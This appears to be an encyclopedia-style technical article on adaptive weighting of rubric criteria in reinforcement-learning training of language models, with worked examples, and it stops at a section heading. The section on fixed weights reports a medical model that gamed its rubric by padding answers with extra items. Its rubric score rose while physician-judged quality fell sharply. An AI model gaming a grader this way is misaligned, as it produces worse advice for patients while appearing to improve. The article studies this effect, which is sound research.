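# Adaptive weighting of evaluation criteria in language-model training

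## Rubrics, criterion weights and the training update

Adaptive weighting of evaluation criteria is a technique for training language models by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the trainer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader checks each answer against several criteria, and the answer's reward is a weighted sum of the results. Adaptive schemes change the weights during training. The simplest ones give a criterion more weight when the model does badly on it. For example, if a medical assistant is reliably polite but seldom asks where the patient lives, the relative weight on asking would rise and the relative weight on politeness would fall.

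The technique grew out of attempts to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer or run the code. A program can't check medical advice this way, because a good reply has to be accurate, complete and safe. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical and science questions, rewarding its answers according to a checklist for each question. They kept the criterion weights fixed and left weights that change during training to future work. Several methods that change the weights during training appeared in 2026, including *Focal Reward*, which puts more weight on criteria that the model's answers seldom satisfy. Most of the direct evidence comes from models with about 1.5 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by present standards.

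### Grading an answer one criterion at a time

The *policy* is the model being trained to answer prompts. A *criterion* is one requirement that a grader can check separately, and a *rubric* is the list of criteria for a prompt, usually with a weight for each.

One rubric in the data of Gunjal and colleagues is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The rubric gives 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, 3 for showing the calculation, 3 for using the patient's own figures and 2 for an optional remark on what the deficit means. It deducts 1 point if the answer doesn't mention the danger of correcting too fast. An answer that applies the formula correctly but recommends its raw result,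 780 milliequivalents, earns the formula points but not the dosing points.

A language model wrote those criteria from a reference answer. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. A negative value marks behaviour an answer should avoid, and the grading procedure in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) deducts those points when the behaviour occurs.

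The *judge* is the model or program that decides whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ask the judge about one criterion at a time, and it returns a one-sentence reason followed by a yes or no. Their prompt includes the criterion's weight and an instruction not to let it affect the verdict. They also tried putting a whole category of criteria into one call, which cost less, but the judge tended to merge or skip items.

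Write sᵢₖ = 1 if answer i meets criterion k and 0 if it does not, and wₖ for the criterion's weight. The reward of answer i is then

Rᵢ = Σₖ wₖ sᵢₖ

that is, the total weight of the criteria it meets. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give this sum as the basic form of a rubric reward. Gunjal and colleagues also divide it by the total of the weights, so that prompts with long and short rubrics have comparable rewards.

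### From rewards to an update

A reward of 11 points means little until one knows what else the policy could have written. The training method in most of this work, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), supplies the comparison. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, which together form a *rollout group*; Gunjal and colleagues and Tyagi and colleagues both use groups of 16. Each answer then receives an *advantage*,

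Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. The trainer raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. A separate penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that the optimizer therefore receives one number per answer and no separate signal for each criterion. Training makes a sentence that asks for the patient's location more or less likely depending on the whole answer's score.

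When all the rewards in a group are equal, σ is zero and the usual implementation sets every advantage to zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the general case for answers graded right or wrong. The update points from the wrong answers towards the right ones and is scaled by σ, so it is zero when the answers are all right or all wrong and largest when they are evenly split.

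Dividing by σ also magnifies small differences. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes eight answers that split seven to one. Here σ is small, and the odd answer out gets an advantage of about 2.6 in size, compared with 1 for every answer in an even split. But by Bay and Yearick's formula, the multiplier on the whole group's update is only 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the even split, because the other seven answers get small advantages.

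### What changes and what stays fixed

An adaptive scheme gives each criterion two separate weights. The *base weight* is the importance that people or a model assigned to the criterion before training. The *training weight* is used to compute the reward at a given step. The trainer periodically measures the policy's performance on each criterion and uses the results to compute new training weights. The measure is commonly the *pass rate*, the share of sampled answers that the judge says meet the criterion.

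The prompts, the criteria and the judge stay the same. Tyagi and colleagues, for instance, change only the step that combines verdicts into a reward, and they score every finished model with the original weights. *MetaRubric* (2026) makes the same separation a design rule, under which reweighting should change emphasis but leave the rubric's priorities in place.

Related methods change parts of training other than the criterion weights. OnlineRubrics, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes, writes new criteria during training by comparing the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) does nearly the reverse of adaptive weighting, because its rubric writer and judge are models with their own parameters while the weights keep preset values. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal, which changes which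 prompts contribute to the update.

### Which weights can steer the update

Tyagi and colleagues classify each criterion in a rollout group as *saturated* if every answer meets it, *dead* if no answer does, and *mixed* if only some do. They found that roughly half of all criteria were saturated or dead for untrained policies.

Subtracting the group average from an answer's reward gives

Rᵢ − μ = Σₖ wₖ (sᵢₖ − pₖ)

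where pₖ is the criterion's pass rate within the group. If criterion k is saturated, sᵢₖ and pₖ are both 1 for every answer and the term is zero. If it is dead, both are 0 and the term is zero again. Put differently, a saturated criterion adds its full weight to every answer, a dead one adds nothing to any of them, and a constant that all the answers share disappears when the average comes off. The weight makes no difference: a saturated criterion worth 10 points cancels as completely as one worth 1.

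For training, Tyagi and colleagues replace a HealthBench criterion that subtracts 8 points for unsafe advice with one that adds 8 points for avoiding it. In a plain weighted sum, this change raises every reward by 8 and leaves the advantages unchanged.

Multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies both Rᵢ − μ and σ by c, so the ratio (Rᵢ − μ)/σ doesn't change. Gunjal and colleagues' formula rescales the weights in this way when it divides by their total, so under GRPO the division has no effect on the advantages within a group.

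*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of both cancellations, in which two answers can each earn up to two points. Totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce the advantages −0.71 and +0.71. The first and third pairs differ by a constant, and the first and second by a factor of two. So within one weighted sum, only the relative weights of the mixed criteria can affect a GRPO update.

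That conclusion depends on some details of the set-up. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by σ. The overall scale of the weights then matters, and totals of 0 and 2 give advantages twice as large as totals of 0 and 1. If the trainer also divides each reward by the total weight, even a saturated criterion has some influence, because its weight increases the divisor and so shrinks the advantages for that prompt.

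Tyagi and colleagues average the verdicts within each category of criteria, then average across categories. Under this scheme, lowering the weight of a dead criterion gives the mixed criteria in its category a larger share of the reward relative to mixed criteria in other categories, and GRPO's division does not undo this shift.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies graded scores, where the judge reports how confident it is that an answer meets a criterion. A criterion's real influence is then its weight times the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that do not. With the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B as judge, that gap averaged about 22 on one dataset, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria, so equally weighted criteria had far from equal influence. A saturated criterion also no longer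 cancels exactly, because the judge's confidence still varies from answer to answer.

Saturation also depends on the sample. A criterion that the policy meets 90% of the time will look saturated in about 19% of groups of 16 and 66% of groups of 4. A trainer who concludes from a single small group that the policy has mastered a criterion will often be wrong.

### Four answers, four criteria

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a health question, and the rubric has four criteria, each with a weight of 1.

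| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: replies in the user's language | met | met | met | met | saturated |
| B: names a nearby clinic | no | no | no | no | dead |
| C: asks for the patient's location | met | no | no | no | mixed |
| D: explains when to seek urgent care | no | met | met | met | mixed |
| Reward, equal weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Reward, C doubled | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
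| Advantage, C doubled | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | |

With equal weights, all four rewards tie at 2, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the verdicts, even though answer 1 differs from the rest. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, adding up the scores before normalizing gives the same advantage to different patterns with the same total. Putting more weight on A or B would not break the tie. With a weight of 10 on A, for example, all four rewards are 11.

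Doubling C breaks the tie. The average reward becomes 2.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, which gives answer 1 an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the others about −0.58. (Software that computes the deviation with G − 1 in place of the group size G gets +1.5 and −0.5.)

Raising C to only 1.01 gives rewards of 2.01, 2, 2 and 2, and dividing by the now tiny standard deviation again gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. In this group, the direction of the update depends on which of C and D has the larger weight, but the size of the difference does not affect the update's strength. Under Dr. GRPO it would. Doubling C gives advantages of +0.75 and −0.25, while raising it to 1.01 gives advantages a hundredth as large.

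The update makes the policy more likely to ask for a location, but it also promotes the one answer that fails D, which never explains when to seek urgent care, and demotes the three that explain it. A scheme that gives more weight to criteria with lower pass rates would produce this update automatically, because answers pass C 25% of the time and D 75% of the time.

In *CriPO*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a criterion *suppressed* when the answers that meet it have a negative total advantage. For D, the total is −1.73. Fixed weights produce the same effect. When Xia and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO on medical questions, more than 25% of samples contained a suppressed criterion throughout training.

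In their own example, a change of weights has the opposite effect. Four answers earn 6, 4, 4 and 3 points. Only the two answers with 4 points meet a minor one-point criterion, and each has a slightly negative advantage of −0.23. Had that criterion been worth 3 points, the rewards would have been 6, 6, 6 and 3, and both answers would have had an advantage of +0.58. Reweighting can therefore raise or lower the advantage of answers that meet a criterion, depending on which criteria occur together in the sampled answers.

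Normalizing each criterion separately before adding, as Liu and colleagues do in GDPO, does not resolve the conflict between C and D. Answer 1 would get +1.73 for C and −1.73 for D, and the other three would each get −0.58 and +0.58, so each answer's total is again zero. Under the GDPO formula, the scores also cancel in a similar tie that Liu and colleagues cite as a case their method separates, where one reward goes to two answers and the other to the third.

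If a fifth answer meets A, C and D, it earns 3 points under equal weights while the others earn 2 each, so its advantage is +2 and each of theirs is −0.5. The total advantage is then positive for both mixed criteria, at +1.5 across the answers that meet C and +0.5 across those that meet D. Doubling C's weight in this group of five raises C's total to +2.25 and lowers D's to −0.5.

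## What fixed weights do as a model improves

In most rubric training, the designers set the criterion weights before the first update and never change them. In a medical rubric, for example, asking where the patient lives counts as much at the last step as at the first. Fixed schemes still differ a good deal, mainly in how they score an answer that misses an important criterion.

### Labels, sums and vetoes

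Gunjal and colleagues give Essential criteria a weight of 1.0, Important ones 0.7, Optional ones 0.3 and Pitfalls 0.9. Each Pitfall describes a mistake, and an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding it. They also tried equal weights, but with one generic list of criteria for every prompt, and that version did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute this to the generic criteria, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of equal weights.

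Any sum of criterion scores lets an answer make up for missing one criterion by meeting others, and several schemes add rules to prevent this. *CARE* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero when an answer breaks any of its rules against gaming the grader. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the other criteria. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains safer tool-using agents, gives a penalty score to only one group of criteria.

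Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, set the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria get only partial credit. Additional criteria count only when neither condition applies.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, two important ones and two optional ones. Answer P misses the essential criterion and meets the other four. Answer Q meets only the essential criterion and one important one.

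| Scheme | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Label weights of Gunjal and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Label weights, zero if the essential criterion fails | 0 | 0.57 |

Only the veto puts Q first. A plain sum would do so if the essential criterion's weight were above 1.3.

When a veto is used with GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer misses the essential criterion, because all the rewards are zero even if the answers differ on everything else. Tyagi and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which the reward is 1 if an answer passes every required criterion and 0 otherwise. In six set-ups (three models on each of two datasets), the trained models scored within 0.2 percentage points of the untrained ones. Training with a plain weighted sum gained between 1.1 and 4.5 points, and averaging scores within categories before combining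 them added another 0.8 to 1.7.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

With fixed weights, a point of reward means the same thing throughout training. If the average reward rises, the sampled answers have improved by the rubric's standard, at least as the judge applies it. This no longer holds if the weights change. Suppose two criteria have pass rates of 90% and 30%, so that with equal weights the average reward is 0.60. If the trainer raises the weaker criterion's weight to three quarters, the average drops to 0.45, although the policy hasn't changed.

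Fixed weights also make runs easier to repeat and compare, which is the reason *RUBAS* gives for using them. And they keep the judge's mistakes from affecting the weights. When a scheme computes weights from the judge's verdicts, a judge that wrongly fails good answers on one criterion also changes how much that criterion counts. Tyagi and colleagues list this as a limitation of POW3R, their own adaptive method.

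A criterion's influence can change even when its weight is fixed. If a criterion has weight w and pass rate p, its contribution to the reward varies across answers with a standard deviation of w√(p(1 − p)). That is 0.5w at a pass rate of 50%, 0.3w at 90% and 0.1w at 99%. So under GRPO, a criterion already loses influence as its pass rate approaches 100%. But the formula is symmetric, so a criterion that 1% of answers meet has as little influence as one that 99% meet.

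Fixed weights make the reward equal the stated priorities, which is an argument in their favor, but the policy may satisfy those priorities in an unwelcome order. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted sum gives a fixed reward for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water can receive the same reward, although the reminder is much easier to produce.

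The paper tests this with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, trained on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long, and the key advice was often buried in them. Length alone doesn't explain the fall, because cutting the answers by 42% did not change the score on the physician-written criteria.

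The incentive to name extra items was visible before training. Editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to name an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point.

Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, and rewarding a group only when all its criteria were met recovered about a third of the loss. The full method, which also rewrites the groups and adds conditions that cancel a group's reward, scored 36.8 on the physician criteria, still well below the untrained model.

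The effect of grouping criteria changes as a model improves, even though the rule is fixed. If criteria pass independently, the gain from improving one is proportional to the product of the others' pass rates. In a group of three, an improvement in one criterion counts for 81% of the group's weight when the other two each pass 90% of the time, but only 4% when they each pass 20% of the time. Emphasis therefore moves towards the last criterion still failing in a nearly complete group, while passing a criterion when the others usually fail adds very little.

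### How much weight gives no signal

Tyagi and colleagues measured how well fixed weights match what a policy can learn from. They sampled groups of answers from two untrained policies, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and Gemma 3 12B, on 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and their own collection of questions about images. A judge graded every answer on every criterion. Depending on the policy and dataset, 17–26% of criteria were saturated and 20–33% were dead. Saturated and dead criteria together held 45–51% of the weight within the rubric's categories.

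The importance assigned to a criterion did not indicate whether a model could learn from it. On the image questions, the mixed share was 51% for low-weight criteria, 52% for middle-weight criteria and 50% for the highest-weight criteria. On HealthBench, it was 59%, 55% and 55%, respectively. This isn't very surprising, since the people who set the weights were judging importance and had no reason to consider how often a particular model would succeed.

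Under a plain weighted sum and GRPO, saturated and dead criteria cancel out of the advantages and do not reduce the contribution of the mixed ones. The 45–51% therefore does not mean that half the training effort is wasted.

A saturated criterion can weaken the mixed criteria in its category relative to those in other categories when the scheme normalizes within categories, as the category-balanced version of Tyagi and colleagues does. Suppose one category contains a saturated and a mixed criterion, each with weight 5, and a second category contains a single mixed criterion, also with weight 5. Each category supplies half the reward, so meeting the mixed criterion adds 0.25 in the first category and 0.5 in the second. The saturated criterion has unintentionally halved the first mixed criterion's influence relative to the second. But if every category had the same share of dead and saturated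 weight, the contributions of all the mixed criteria would shrink by the same factor, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo the change.

Dead criteria are a more serious problem. Reweighting alone can't solve it, because none of the sampled answers shows the behaviour to be reinforced. Judging answers against these criteria still uses compute.

Judge errors create another loss. Suppose the policy has fully mastered a criterion, but the judge wrongly fails 5% of the answers. Then 56% of groups of 16 answers will contain at least one false failure. In those groups the criterion will look mixed, and its full weight will act on noise. The 5% rate is illustrative, but the training judge of Tyagi and colleagues disagreed with a stronger reference judge on 8.6% of verdicts.

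Both policies were untrained, so these measurements describe the start of training. They do not show how quickly criteria move from dead to mixed to saturated, or whether they move together.

### Criteria that improve at different times

*SAW* (He, Bi et al., 2026) tracks two scores during training on a tool-calling task. The format score measures whether the output has the required format, and the correctness score measures how well the tool calls match the correct ones. With equal fixed weights, correctness rose quickly and levelled off around steps 25–30. Format stayed near zero during that rise and improved rapidly only afterwards. By then, correctness scores within a batch were nearly uniform, so most of the usable differences between answers were in format.

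He and colleagues argue that fixed weights do harm in this phase because small leftover differences in the nearly perfect score interfere with the score that still needs to improve. In their constructed example, four answers have nearly perfect scores on the first measure, with meaningless differences of up to 0.03 either way. On the second, only answer 1 earns anything, a score of 0.04. This puts it 0.03 above average on the second measure, but by chance it is 0.03 below average on the first. Its advantage is therefore zero, while answer 2, which was lucky on the first measure, gets +1.63. Graded scores and judge errors can cause this problem, but exact pass/fail verdicts would not, because every answer would then get the same score on a saturated criterion and the criterion would cancel completely.

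The tool-calling run is weaker evidence against fixed weights in general than it first appears. Correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so with equal weights, correctness could move the reward by up to six points and format by only one. That difference alone could have slowed improvement in format, and a larger fixed weight on format might have removed part of the delay. A score can also level off before the model masters the task. After equal-weight GRPO training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 32.55% on an outside tool-calling benchmark, up from 31.25%.

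Uneven learning also appears elsewhere. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for one objective at a time. Answers were shortest around step 165, while clarity peaked after step 240. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found a related problem, which they call a "seesaw effect": training a 30-billion-parameter model on strict instruction-following and open-ended creative tasks together often lowered overall performance. They trained on instruction-following first and added the creative tasks later, which they present only as a practical workaround.

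### Trade-offs that no fixed sum selects

Lu and colleagues also make a theoretical objection, which would hold even if every criterion gave a clean signal. They claim that a fixed weighted sum can't reach the inward-curving parts of the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

Suppose training could produce three policies, scored on accuracy and brevity:

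- A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on brevity.
- B scores 0.1 on accuracy and 0.9 on brevity.
- C scores 0.45 on both.

Policy A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on brevity, policy B scores the reverse, and policy C scores 0.45 on both. No policy beats another on both objectives, so all three are on the Pareto front. If accuracy has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, A totals 0.1 + 0.8w, B totals 0.9 − 0.8w and C always totals 0.45. The better of A and B always totals at least 0.5, so no value of w selects C. Someone who needs at least 0.4 on each objective would want C but could not get it by choosing weights. If C scored 0.55 on both, any w between about 0.44 and 0.56 would select it.

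The mathematics is sound, but its bearing on language models is less clear. A policy samples its answers, so it could answer like A half the time and like B the other half, giving average scores of 0.5 and 0.5, which beats C. If a policy can mix freely, the front of average scores has no inward curves. Lu and colleagues reply in effect that the front depends on what the model's parameters can produce, and that the relation between parameters and scores is complex. That may be true, but their experiments do not establish the front's shape.

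Changing the weights doesn't make C a stable result either, because the trainer is always maximizing some weighted sum, and every weighted sum ranks A or B above C. Training might still pass close to C, and a checkpoint saved there would preserve it. This affects how to read Lu and colleagues' results, since they score each run by the best trade-offs among its checkpoints.

### Rewarding progress on the front

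Their first method keeps the human-chosen weights and multiplies the whole reward by a number that depends on recent progress. After each update, the trainer tests the policy on validation problems and calculates how much the new checkpoint adds to the *hypervolume*, the region of scores that at least one checkpoint equals or beats on every objective. If earlier checkpoints scored (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), the region has an area of 0.48. A new checkpoint at (0.6, 0.6) adds a square of area 0.04. The multiplier for the next step is

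0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

where ΔHV is the added volume, here 0.04, which gives 0.56. A checkpoint that adds nothing gives 0.5.

Every answer gets the same multiplier, so the relative weights of the objectives never change. In standard GRPO, the multiplier should have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation removes any common factor. In the usual forms of REINFORCE and RLOO, two other training algorithms in the study, the multiplier isn't cancelled and makes the update larger after progress. The method therefore behaves more like an adjustable learning rate than a reweighting of criteria, and it doesn't give more weight to the weakest objective.

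Lu and colleagues tested adaptive weighting with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. They scored answers on accuracy, length and clarity, with clarity defined as the use of step words such as "first" and "second". They used three sets of base weights with each of three algorithms. Adaptive weighting gave higher accuracy than fixed weights in seven of the nine comparisons and improved all three measures in four.

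Accuracy in the GRPO runs also differed from the baseline, rising from 83.2% to 85.0% with one set of weights and falling to 82.5% with another. If the implementation was standard, differences of that size must be largely due to chance, and the gains under the other algorithms are not much bigger. REINFORCE results varied so much between runs with the same settings that each configuration was run three times and only the fastest-converging run was reported.

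### Following the gradients

The second method does change the relative weights. It needs no human preferences and starts from equal weights. At each step the trainer computes a gradient for every objective, meaning the direction in parameter space that would improve that objective fastest. It then scores each objective by

Iᵢ = ∇Jᵢ · Σₖ ∇Jₖ

where ∇Jᵢ is the gradient of objective i and the sum runs over all the objectives, including i itself. The score is large when an objective's gradient is long and points the same way as the others. The trainer multiplies each weight by exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where η is a step size and μ limits how fast the weights move, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the step sizes shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum.

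The rule is derived by finding the weights that would most improve the equally weighted total after one small step. To first order, the improvement is proportional to Σᵢ wᵢIᵢ, so weight should move towards objectives with a large Iᵢ. This is in tension with the Pareto argument, because the target is itself a fixed linear sum. The weights change during training, but they are chosen to improve a total on which C could never score higher than both A and B.

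If three objectives have gradients (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 0) for clarity and (0, 1) for brevity, the gradients add up to (3, 1). The scores are then 6, 3 and 1, and brevity loses weight because its gradient is short and at right angles to the other two. The calculation doesn't measure how well the policy does on brevity. It favors objectives with more influence on the total, which are sometimes the ones the policy is weak on. Lu and colleagues interpret a long gradient as a sign that the policy has not yet learned an objective well. For pass/fail criteria this is only partly true, because the gradient is zero both when the policy always passes and when it always fails. The method would therefore move weight away from an objective the policy always fails, as long as others had positive scores.

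In their runs, the weight on conciseness fell quickly to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy, whose weight kept growing. They attribute this to accuracy being harder to learn. But models trained only for accuracy also stayed similar to models trained only for clarity, so the two gradients probably supported each other, which would also raise accuracy's weight under the rule.

The table compares the method with the fixed weights that favoured brevity and clarity (0.375 each, with 0.25 for accuracy). Each cell gives accuracy, average length in tokens and clarity. The last column comes from the hypervolume experiment, which used the same model and dataset but a constant learning rate and ordinary limits on the size of each update.

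| Algorithm | Fixed weights, gradient experiment | Gradient-based weights | Fixed weights, hypervolume experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.5%, 842, 95.0% | 83.6%, 650, 98.0% | 83.7%, 650, 97.0% |
| REINFORCE | 75.5%, 1,361, 82.5% | 80.2%, 1,202, 86.8% | 77.8%, 676, 98.5% |
| RLOO | 83.0%, 824, 94.0% | 82.0%, 701, 98.0% | 83.0%, 565, 96.7% |

Compared with the baselines from its own experiment, the method gives shorter and clearer answers in every row and loses accuracy only under RLOO. These gains are much less impressive next to the last column, where fixed weights with different optimizer settings do almost exactly as well under GRPO and give shorter and slightly more accurate answers under RLOO. Choosing those settings seems to matter at least as much as changing the weights during training. Lu and colleagues also ran tests on other datasets with the same constant learning rate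 for every method, and there the gradient-based weights gave the best overall trade-offs. With two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shortening the answers reduced accuracy, and both of their methods helped little.

He and colleagues tested the gradient method separately on tool calling, with mixed results. Adding it to GRPO raised benchmark accuracy from 32.55% to 33.41% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 36.27% to 35.60% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Adding it to GDPO, which normalizes each score separately, raised accuracy by 0.11 and 0.85 points, respectively. On a summarization task, the method raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.76 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 18.94 with GDPO.

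The extra gradients take substantial time to compute. Lu and colleagues report that the method reached its best trade-offs in about six fewer steps on average, out of roughly 70. In the tool-calling tests, each step took 159–189% longer than with fixed weights, so a saving of that size would not come close to offsetting the added time.

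## Giving more weight to criteria with more room to improve

*Focal Reward* uses the judge's scores, rather than extra gradients, to estimate how much room for improvement each criterion has left, then raises the weights of the criteria with the most room. It recalculates the weights for every rollout group, so each set of weights applies to one prompt at one point in training.

### From scores to weights

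For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers. The judge reads them in pairs, each pair in both orders, and scores both answers on every criterion. A strict requirement earns 10 or 0, while a quality such as clarity earns anything from 0 to 10. The trainer then works through five steps:

1. Add up the scores with the base weights and compare the totals within each pair. An answer gets 2 points for winning by at least 1, 1 point for a narrower win, and −2 or −1 for the corresponding losses. Its provisional reward Rᵢ is the sum over its seven opponents.
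2. Give each answer a share of the group proportional to exp(Rᵢ/T), with T = 10, so that better answers count more.
3. Average the scores on each criterion using these shares and divide by 10. The result, Pₖ, is the criterion's estimated saturation, from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each base weight by (1 − Pₖ + ε)^γ, where γ = 2 and ε is a small positive constant, and rescale the weights to their old total.
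5. Repeat the comparisons with the new weights and the same scores. The resulting rewards produce the advantages.

The formula in step 4 comes from focal loss, a technique from object detection. With γ = 2, halving a criterion's shortfall cuts its weight to about a quarter before rescaling.

Unlike in ordinary GRPO, rescaling the weights makes a difference here, because a win counts double when the margin is at least 1. Doubling all the weights would make some narrow wins count double.

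In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the model to pretend to be Tong Chi Ming, a man living in the UK. The rubric's one strict requirement is to write in the first person as that man. This requirement has a saturation of 0.55, against 0.80 to 0.92 for the other five criteria, and its share of the total weight rises from 37.5% to 78.2%. By the third pass through the data, the model trained with fixed weights was still writing a third-person profile, which scored 2.0 on the requirement. The model trained with adaptive weights introduced itself as Tong Chi Ming and scored 10.0. The two models' scores on each of the other criteria differed by at most 0.8. Because the case was selected to illustrate the method, it doesn't show how often the method works.

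### Why the better answers count more

A plain average over the group combines the shortcomings of good answers with those of bad ones. *Focal Reward* argues that a policy improves mainly through the choice among its competitive answers, so the criterion weights should reflect what those answers still lack.

Suppose the eight answers form a strict ranking and every win is clear. The rewards run from 14 down to −14 in steps of 4. The top answer counts for 34% of the weighted average, the bottom one for 2%, and the top four together for 83%. If only the top four meet criterion X and only the bottom four meet criterion Y, both criteria have a pass rate of 50%, so a plain average would treat them alike. The weighted average gives X a saturation of 0.83 and Y a saturation of 0.17. With γ = 2, Y gets about 25 times as much weight as X.

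Y might be a requirement that otherwise good answers neglect, such as writing in the first person, or a badly worded criterion that good answers fail for good reasons. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

The saturation estimate is also partly circular, because the method ranks answers by the base weights. A criterion with a large base weight moves the answers that meet it up the ranking, which raises its estimated saturation and lowers its training weight. The method therefore tends to cut the most heavily weighted criteria by more than their pass rates alone would justify.

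The paper proves that the average concentrates on a leading set of answers if a clear gap in reward separates them from the rest. With m leading answers out of G and a gap of δ, the others have a combined share of at most

((G − m)/m) · exp(−δ/T)

This guarantee is weak at the paper's settings. In a group of eight, δ can't exceed 16, so with T = 10 the bound is at best 20% for a leading set of four. For a single leading answer, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

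### What the two theorems assume and prove

Both theorems concern a random pair of answers to the same prompt, one of which would be more useful to reinforce. The first assumes that this answer scores at least as high as the other on every criterion, on average, with an expected lead of ηₖ on criterion k. It also assumes that large deviations from these averages are rare. For any non-negative weights aₖ, the probability that the weighted comparison fails to favour the right answer is then at most

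exp(−½ (Σₖ aₖηₖ)² / V)

where V limits the variance of the weighted total. In other words, errors become less likely as the signal grows relative to the noise. This is true of any weights, including fixed ones, and it gives no reason to favour weak criteria.

That reason comes from the second theorem's extra assumptions. The theorem assumes that the noise is equally large on every criterion and uncorrelated between criteria, and that the expected lead ηₖ is proportional to wₖHₖ^γ₀. Here wₖ is the base weight, Hₖ is the room for improvement left among the best answers, and γ₀ is a positive constant. Under these assumptions, the weights that minimize the error bound are also proportional to wₖHₖ^γ₀, which is the formula from step 4 with H in place of its estimate 1 − P. Fixed weights give an equally good bound when every criterion has the same room for improvement, and a worse one the more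 unevenly that room is spread.

This nearly restates the assumption that the useful signal grows with the room for improvement. If the signal does grow that way, the weights should too, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. The assumption fails for a dead criterion, where H is 1. It implies the largest possible signal for a given base weight, but the actual signal is zero because no two sampled answers differ on the criterion. The paper presents the theory as an account of how reward is allocated at one point in training, and does not claim to prove that training converges.

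A further proposition shows that if a judge adds a constant to every score on one criterion, all the comparisons between answers stay the same, but the criterion's saturation changes. Suppose two criteria have equal base weights and both deserve a saturation of 0.8. If a judge marks one of them a point too low throughout, it gets a saturation of 0.7 and 2.25 times the other's weight, although the policy is no worse at it. This is a practical weakness, because the method needs a judge whose scores mean the same thing across criteria, not just one who can rank answers.

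### The four-answer example again

In the earlier example, four answers to a health question all scored 2 points under equal weights. Because they tied, they count equally, and each criterion's saturation is its pass rate. The policy asks for the user's location (criterion C) 25% of the time and explains when to seek urgent care (criterion D) 75% of the time. Without ε, the formula gives multipliers of 0.75² = 0.5625 for C and 0.25² = 0.0625 for D, a ratio of nine to one.

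Criterion B, naming a nearby clinic, gets an even larger multiplier, 1, because no answer meets it. After rescaling to the old total of 4, the weights are 0 for A, 2.46 for B, 1.38 for C and 0.15 for D. Although B has 62% of the weight, it contributes nothing to the update in a plain weighted sum.

Under GRPO, the advantages are the same as when C's weight was only doubled. The size of the ratio affects them only if there is a fifth answer that meets A, C and D. The pass rates are then 40% for C and 80% for D, and a rule based on plain pass rates with γ = 2 again weights C nine times as heavily as D. A gentler rule than this is used elsewhere.

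### An additive rule

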